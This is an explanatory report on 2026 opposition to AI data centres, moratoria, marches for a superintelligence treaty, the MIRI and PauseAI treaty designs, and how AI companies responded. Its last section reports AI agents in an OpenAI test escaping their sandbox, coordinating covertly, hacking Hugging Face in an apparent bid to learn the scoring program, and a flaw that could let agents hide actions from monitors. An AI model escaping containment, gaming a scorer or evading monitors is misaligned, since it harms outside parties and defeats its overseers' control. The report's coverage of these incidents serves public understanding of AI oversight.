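A data centre is a building full of computer servers, and companies train and run frontier models in the largest ones. A typical data centre built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

A data centre developer often needs a zoning change from the local council, a connection to the electricity grid, and water for cooling. If it burns gas on the site, it also needs an air pollution permit. Residents can speak at hearings on these applications, vote out the officials who decide them, or ask a court to cancel an approval. A council's refusal to rezone farmland stands until the council changes its mind or a court overturns it, whereas Stop AI's chain kept OpenAI's door shut only until police cut it.

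### How many projects residents have blocked or delayed

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs that sells reports on local opposition. It counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed:

- Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers about two years to early 2025. Opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion.
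- The total for all of 2025 was roughly $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026).
- Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for January to March 2026.
- From April to June 2026 it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion.

The public summary for early 2026 does not define "delayed", so a postponed hearing might count the same as a two-year lawsuit. It also combines delayed projects with blocked ones and gives no separate figure for projects that developers withdrew. In the earliest count, nearly three-quarters of the money was in projects that were only delayed. If that share held in the first half of 2026, opponents would have blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion in projects. Even that estimate may be too high, because a project delayed in both quarters could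 be counted twice.

Some of these projects might have been late even without local opposition. In *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), the energy research firm Sightline Climate blames delays on shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Construction Dive (2026) quotes a contractor who often waits 40 to 60 weeks or more for electrical equipment.

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, but had reached only 843 by the summer. The number of planned projects in one database tripled between March and August. Much of that increase probably came from better record-keeping, since the database also shows the number of operating data centres more than doubling in five months, far faster than anyone could build them. Still, there is no sign that opposition has reduced total construction.

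### Tucson, Saline Township and Iver

In Tucson, Arizona, the developer Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data centre campus, Project Blue, on 290 acres outside the city. County supervisors narrowly agreed in June 2025 to sell and rezone the land. But the plan also required the city to annex the site so that the city could supply its water. Residents objected to the project's demand for water and power in a desert, and to the secrecy around the project, whose intended user was Amazon's cloud business. After crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexation.

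Beale then redesigned the cooling system to use much less water and continued with the project outside the city. State regulators approved its electricity contract that December. The residents had won because Beale needed city water, so they lost most of their power over the project once Beale no longer needed it.

Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried and failed to block a data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Residents wanted to protect farmland and worried about water and electricity bills. The township board voted 4–1 in September 2025 against rezoning the land. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township had little money for a long case and settled within weeks. The settlement allowed construction in return for about $14 million for fire services,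 farmland preservation and other local projects.

In England, residents and Buckinghamshire Council opposed a data centre on protected green belt land at Iver, beside the M25 motorway. The council refused permission, but the housing secretary, Angela Rayner, overruled it in July 2025. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, took the government to court because it had not required a full environmental assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error and that the court should cancel the permission. The campaigners won on procedure, so ministers could approve the same building again after a proper assessment.

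### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

Several measures apply only to sites above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that voters in the other places either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six places that specifically voted for a ban and a halt to planned facilities. State laws may also protect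 projects that already have approval.

Where data centre bans were on the ballot, voters supported them by wide margins. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% of voters supported a ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure prohibits, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

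Places that put a data centre on the ballot are likely to have unusually strong opposition, so these results can't be applied directly to the whole country. But national polls also show opposition. An August survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75% of people opposed data centres in their own communities.

### The Texas pause

Texas had sought data centres more eagerly than almost any other state, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called it the epicentre of AI. On 3 August 2026 he told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had completed an audit. Developers had to disclose their funding, tax breaks, owners, power and water use, and plans for dealing with noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that only 28 of 377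 companies had answered an earlier state survey on water and power.

More than 1,800 projects, most of them data centres, were waiting for a connection from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. They had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. At OpenAI's Abilene campus, one of the largest in the world, the buildings Oracle had delivered by September accounted for about 0.6 gigawatts, so the queue was equivalent to more than 750 campuses of that size. Many of the projects were speculative. The state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) gave a more realistic measure of the pause's effect, reporting that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays.

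The August order did not cover data centres in parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve, such as El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* noted that developers could avoid the pause by installing gas generators, which would expose neighbours to more pollution than a grid connection. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle".

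Abbott partly closed this gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Two environmental groups found that the agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

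Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Less than two weeks later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres affect communities. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November after an eight-week halt on permits, although ERCOT was not due to report its findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

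SpaceX appears to have received the first permit after the freeze, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase on the Gulf coast (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that local activists had protested against the project, saying it would use up water and raise energy bills. Hinojosa has said she will keep approvals paused until legislators pass new rules, but she does not take office until 19 January 2027, and some developers may have the permits they need by then.

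### New York and the proposed national moratorium

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for up to a year for new data centres using 50 megawatts or more, while officials write common standards. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the largest data centres had not generally come to New York, which made the moratorium easier to impose than one in Texas or Virginia would be.

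Maine's legislature had passed a data-centre moratorium earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes a law that protects the public from what the bill calls "the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). More than 230 organisations had asked Congress for a moratorium in December 2025, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*.

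Sanders's bill for a national moratorium had little chance when he introduced it, and most legislators in both parties rejected the idea. Its prospects have improved since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 17 November Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined colleagues and two newly elected members to call for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

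### How far this is opposition to frontier AI

Data Center Watch's earliest count found that opponents were mostly motivated by local concerns such as bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. People who oppose a data centre in their town may still use ChatGPT every day.

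An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who were thinking about the technology from those thinking about their electricity bills.

Sen. Bernie Sanders has tried hardest to connect opposition to data centres with concern about the dangers of advanced AI. His announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The first finding in a draft of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), cites warnings of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. But companies could keep training more capable models in the data centres they already have, so a halt to construction would not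 pause development. The conditions for lifting the moratorium also cover energy bills, climate change, lost jobs and union labour, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Congress could spend most of its effort on those and write only weak rules on frontier models.

New York dealt with data centres and AI safety separately. On the day of the data-centre moratorium, Governor Hochul also announced a state office that would focus first on advanced AI and give developers a way to report serious safety incidents. The state could lift the moratorium whether or not the office had made any model safer.

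### Whether the two movements should join forces

Groups that want to stop frontier AI have good reasons to want residents who oppose data centres as allies. These residents have hundreds of local groups, support from both parties, and the power to cost developers a lot of money. Any pause would probably have to limit computing power, which companies keep in data centres. Stop AI already names data centres as blockade targets, and the Sunrise Movement links them to jobs and corporate power. If residents delay enough construction, governments will also have more time to agree on rules before companies can train much larger models.

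Developers can satisfy most residents without slowing AI development. They can pay for their own power lines, recycle their cooling water, or build somewhere with fewer neighbours. After Tucson's council rejected Project Blue, for example, the developer changed the cooling system. Such changes do not address the concerns of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

Local victories may help the largest AI companies. The National Law Review notes that new limits make existing data centres more valuable because they face less competition. A frontier developer that already has enough computing power could benefit if smaller rivals can't build. If projects move abroad, inspectors may also find it harder to check whether companies are keeping to a pause.

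Residents also take a risk by allying with campaigners against superintelligence. A farmer who objects to noise can win over a Republican county board more easily if he does not also have to defend a claim that AI may kill everyone. The campaigners would therefore do better to concentrate on the national bill than to join every zoning dispute, where they can add only a few voices. By pressing Congress for conditions on frontier models, they might change the purpose of the moratorium.

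### The industry's reply

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. "Supported" jobs can include those at suppliers and at shops where workers spend their wages, so the total is a poor guide to how many people a new data centre will employ. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

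The tax case for data centres is stronger in some towns. Abilene expects about $30 million a year from the project even after a tax discount, and its sales tax revenue was 34% higher in the first months of 2026 than a year before. But rents there have risen by nearly 50%. Tax breaks for data centres also cost Texas about $1 billion a year, so a town may gain at the expense of the rest of the state.

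Sam Altman has responded to complaints about water by saying that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much as growing one almond. That figure measures water per query, but residents care about how much one site takes from their own supply. Tom's Hardware describes a project that used 29 million gallons in 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. That averages only about 64,000 gallons a day, which the ten-year ban in Kansas would have allowed.

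Companies also warn that restrictions will send investment elsewhere. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably do so (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Trump has said that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

The argument about China applies mainly to the national bill. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a national moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with him. When one town refuses a data centre, the developer can build in another, and the United States loses little. A national moratorium would remove that option while Chinese companies kept building. Supporters can answer that the delay is worth it if AI is as dangerous as the bill suggests, but a lasting halt would be much easier to defend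 if China also agreed to one.

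## The marches for a treaty banning superintelligence

On 14 November 2026, five days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, protesters in San Francisco, Washington, Paris and other cities called on the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The presidents announced no such negotiations. Trump said they would create some common safety mechanisms, and his Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

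### Why the marchers turned to governments

Stop the AI Race had spent most of the year asking chief executives for a conditional pause. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended its November march, told AFP that he now wanted a treaty because if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would (Zougla.gr, 2026). Clémence Peyrot, who runs Pause IA, PauseAI's French counterpart, also thought that only an agreement between states could end the race, and said people could not rely on companies to keep them safe.

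A national law would solve only the first half of Davis's problem, by binding every American company at once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

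MIRI concludes that a ban in one country is not useful, but PauseAI, in its proposal, calls on individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately. PauseAI doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others continue.

PauseAI has a point, because the six months are only the time a Chinese company would need to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. Getting beyond that level might take longer, since the company could no longer learn from newer American models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence. A pause in the United States alone might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, but would not prevent it.

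### The pledge to march if 100,000 others do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its website asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty, under the slogan "Don't Build It". The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge. According to the site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page, the organisers would then set a date with at least a month's notice, unless an emergency had caused the surge in pledges. If they never reach the target, they will turn to other strategies.

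The organisers reason that marches can be powerful when large but "can send the wrong message if they're small." A politician who sees 50 people outside the Capitol may conclude that hardly anyone cares, even if polls show otherwise. Small turnout has been a real risk in Washington. PauseAI DC's undated event page, *DC March for an AI Treaty*, lists seven people as having gone to a march from the Capitol to the State Department.

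The pledge also removes the risk that signers will travel across the country only to stand in a tiny crowd. Like the proposed pledge for AI researchers, it takes effect only once enough people have agreed to act.

In the latest available count, from the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target. A separate counter showed that 1,896 people had asked for updates. Both counts are public, so politicians can see how low support is even if no march takes place.

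Waiting for a large crowd also means giving up small protests, which sometimes grow into large ones. Greta Thunberg began her school strike for the climate alone in August 2018, and more than a million people joined a single day of strikes the following March. Most lone protesters never attract such a following, so her example shows only that a small protest can grow. PauseAI UK, unlike MIRI, has built up its crowds from one march to the next.

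### The marches of 14 November

About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to an AFP report carried by TVN-2, a Panamanian broadcaster. It was Stop the AI Race's fourth demonstration since March. September's weekday march had drawn about two dozen people, and July's had drawn more than 200. The marchers followed a brass band, and some placards compared the AI race to a run towards a cliff. Davis carried a picture he had made with AI, showing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as humanoid athletes refusing to compete.

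Peyrot put the turnout in Paris at about 100. Stop the AI Race had announced gatherings in about 20 cities, including Montreal and Berlin, and a post on X described marchers in New York. It isn't clear how many gatherings took place. Even if all 20 had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the worldwide total would have been about 3,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares joined a march in Washington that day. AFP gave no crowd figure, and the size remains unknown. It was almost certainly not the march that people had pledged to join. Pledges would have had to grow almost a hundredfold in less than five months to leave time for the promised notice. A crowd of 100,000 would also have been the main news of the day, but AFP led with the 150 people in San Francisco.

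The two men's presence suggests that they see some value in smaller protests too. Joining did not break the terms of their pledge. The website offers to tell people about other marches near them, and Soares had already spoken at the March protest in San Francisco.

The turnout did not discourage Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley. She told AFP that the movement might sound like a whisper, but that many people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

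### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, their third meeting of 2026. Their earlier meetings had produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. These included a channel for discussing AI safety, which they agreed to set up in September.

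The clearest new commitment concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This seems to go further than a 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But taking part could mean only approving a list of targets in a few seconds, and Bessent did not explain what counts as a major action or how either side would check the other.

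Trump's own account was vaguer. He said he and Xi had agreed to create "some common safety mechanisms", according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* (quotation translated from Polish). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed what the word meant.

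The lack of a definition matters because Trump and his officials use "super intelligence", or "SI", as a name for AI in general, while the marchers wanted to ban something much more specific. After the September summit, the White House claimed that both presidents had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. When Trump says he discussed superintelligence with Xi, he may therefore mean chatbots and military software.

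Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's official news agency said Xi wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither president is known to have proposed limiting how powerful a model either country may build.

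Competition over chips also continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump told reporters after the summit that chip exports had helped other countries catch up in AI. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

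### Two designs for a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty and PauseAI's proposal both borrow from the rules on nuclear technology. MIRI published its draft in November 2025, although AFP dated it to May 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft's 15 articles, appeared in May 2026. The draft's first article follows the opening of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. PauseAI's proposal emphasises a new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The latest known revision of that proposal dates from February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025).

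| | MIRI's draft | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training powerful general AI without a guarantee of safety; releasing models with dangerous capabilities |
| Threshold | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model; supervision above 10<sup>22</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, or an expected score above 86% on a general knowledge test |
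| Inspection | Large groups of chips only in monitored sites; US and Chinese inspectors; short-notice visits | Approval and oversight of training by an international agency; chip tracking, energy monitoring and site visits |
| Enforcement | Loss of hardware, sanctions, and cyber or military attack as a last resort | Refusal of approval; no stated penalties for a country that disobeys |
| Condition for lifting | Not fixed; suggestions include a years-long record of success in alignment research | Proof of safety, plus strong democratic control |

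MIRI's limit on training is ten times lower than PauseAI's. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so PauseAI's limit would have covered the leading models of that year. MIRI's would also forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, but the separate, lower limit on further training would stop companies from getting around the ban by continually improving them.

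PauseAI's threshold of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, could catch models that become more capable through better training methods without using more computing power. PauseAI (2024) had referred only to models more capable than GPT-4, which scored about 86%. But much smaller models have since matched that score, so the rule now covers many systems that people wouldn't call frontier AI.

The two plans also differ on how to reach international agreement. PauseAI wants every country to support the treaty but does not want any one country to be able to veto it. It does not explain what would happen to a country that refuses to join. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement first and then persuade or pressure others to join. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

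Neither proposal sets an end date for the ban. PauseAI says that if alignment proves impossible, companies should never be allowed to train such systems. MIRI suggests a halt could last decades and might end with a single AI project under global supervision. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence also set conditions instead of a date, including public support, which is not among MIRI's suggested conditions.

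### Whether MIRI's limits would hold

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without supervision. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Training typically reaches perhaps 40% of that speed, so 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, which makes the limit hard to break in secret with a small group of chips.

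The same 16 chips would reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, at which the treaty requires supervision, in about 18 days. Inspectors would mostly have to rely on people to report these smaller runs.

MIRI's limits, like the computing limit that Michaël Trazzi has proposed, would weaken as training methods improved, so MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Its draft would control or ban work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable. Research on specialised systems such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis could continue. PauseAI suggests only that governments consider limits on publishing new training methods.

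Restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of MIRI's plan and the hardest to check, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, while chips sit in buildings where officials can count them. MIRI would use interviews, intelligence services and protection for whistleblowers, and argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A government could monitor that many people, but it could also misuse that power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a private company with sole control of superintelligence would be worse.

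Another weakness in MIRI's rules for decisions is that the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. The two countries would initially be the only members of the executive council, which must unanimously approve short-notice inspections. A separate draft on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem with a council of 15 countries that could order an inspection by majority vote. The two leading AI powers might be less willing to sign that version because they could be outvoted.

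MIRI's draft treaty would allow a country, as a last resort, to attack a site where someone is building superintelligence. The country would first have to try other measures, except in an emergency, and would have to end the attack once the work stopped. MIRI argues that a government that feared for its people's survival might attack even without a treaty, so a treaty with clear rules and peaceful alternatives would make war less likely. That argument is plausible if the violator is a small country with a secret data centre, but much weaker if it is the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Those two countries would have to rely mainly on sanctions against each other and the threat to resume their own work.

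### Whether China would cheat

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the best-informed case against expecting China to keep an agreement. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, and wrote the article before Trump and Xi's first meeting of 2026. He gives several reasons for doubt:

- China's main fear is falling further behind. McGuire put it eight months behind the United States and thought it would reject any limit that stopped it from catching up.
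- When the two governments held talks on AI safety in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts. China sent diplomats, who complained about restrictions on chip exports.
- Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make.
- The United States and the Soviet Union made no real progress on nuclear arms control until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both of them. China's leaders have had no similar experience.

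McGuire also says nobody could verify an agreement. He would rather tighten export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China might then accept limits out of fear of American AI, and would be less likely to cheat because it would worry about being caught.

Campaigners reply that the treaty does not depend on trust. Scher and colleagues assume that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they propose that inspectors find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what large groups of them are used for. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. This concentration makes new chips much easier to track than ordinary computers.

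Treaty supporters have a good answer on new chips, but existing ones are a bigger problem. McGuire reports that Chinese buyers already smuggle American chips, and these would be the hardest for inspectors to find. A secret group of 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $30 million, could reach MIRI's limit in a month. It would still need about eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a scale the largest training runs had passed by 2025. Cheating this way would be easy to start but would not quickly produce a frontier model, unless Chinese researchers had also secretly found much better methods. MIRI's plan to rely partly on whistleblowers may work less well in China, where the state can punish them severely.

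The campaigners have some evidence that China would act in good faith. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition that wants an AI treaty, points out that Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. Xi did so again in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global rules. Guerreschi's model is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The plan is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own atomic bomb three years later.

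Xi's speeches don't prove that he would accept inspectors, but China might have more to gain from a treaty than McGuire suggests. McGuire is mainly concerned with limits on China, whereas MIRI's draft would stop both countries. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, while China would give up its chance to catch up. American leaders may find this harder to accept than Chinese leaders would.

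McGuire's alternative could also leave it too late for a treaty. While the United States extended its lead, its companies would be building more powerful models as fast as they could, and superintelligence might arrive before China agreed to negotiate. His plan makes sense to someone who thinks a hostile China is the main danger, but not to marchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone whichever country builds it.

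McGuire and MIRI agree that governments are not ready for a binding treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and MIRI thinks a frightening accident or a surge of public support might create it. Until then, MIRI proposes smaller steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials, warn each other about major training runs, and test ways to verify limits. The safety channel agreed in September resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has yet shown any intention of taking the later ones.

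## What the protests changed

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and the US government took several steps towards what protesters had asked for. OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Donald Trump. The protests probably had little influence on most of these steps. OpenAI and Amodei said they were reacting to AI agents that had escaped from a test and attacked another company, and to the growing abilities of newer models.

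The dates show how easy it would be to credit the wrong cause:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | More than 200 people march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
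| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 17 September | About two dozen people rally outside the Dreamforce conference |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model gains internet access, and OpenAI pauses its most advanced training until 1 October |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |

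### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, agents running on these models exploited an unknown software bug to escape the closed test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents had picked out Hugging Face as a likely source of models and data for completing the test.

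METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models around the same time, though those companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

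OpenAI first reacted on 7 August by stopping some work on its Astra model because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", as Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* reported. On 18 August it said that it had suspended reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while the company did smaller runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the reasons.

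OpenAI's August pause looks much more like a response to the break-in than to the July march. The march passed OpenAI's headquarters on the day the attack began, so comparing the company's behaviour before and after that day cannot show which of them led to the pause. During the pause, however, OpenAI isolated untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and expanded a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the aim was to prevent "something like Hugging Face from happening again". The marchers had asked Sam Altman to promise to stop if his rivals did. He stopped some training while his rivals carried on, and restarted it when OpenAI was satisfied with its own defences.

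OpenAI's September pause, an 11-day suspension of training for its most capable models, also came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some reached the live internet and others found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October.

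Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer this made the company. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

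OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The cancellation falls short of the pause in development that Michaël Trazzi's campaign wants.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" came closer to the protesters' concerns because it was about the whole industry. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei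 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

The signers were a small share of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening. Senior people signed at much higher rates.

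The letter's signers had not yet asked anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many signatures because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one. One signer at OpenAI wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, who had spoken at the March protest, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, when many signers were thinking about human extinction.

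According to Axios, company founders and chief scientists were taking up a campaign for a slowdown that AI sceptics, academics and data centre opponents used to lead. The critics came first, but many of the insiders had worried about losing control of AI for years and could have come to support a slowdown without the protests. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. Anthropic, in endorsing the letter, pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves.

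If the protests influenced the letter, they probably did so through employees. The marches went past their offices, and some people who work in AI joined the one on 11 July, 17 days before the letter appeared. But news of the Hugging Face hack also broke during those 17 days. Without evidence such as the signers' own accounts of what changed their minds, researchers have no good way to distinguish the effect of the march from that of the hack.

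### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

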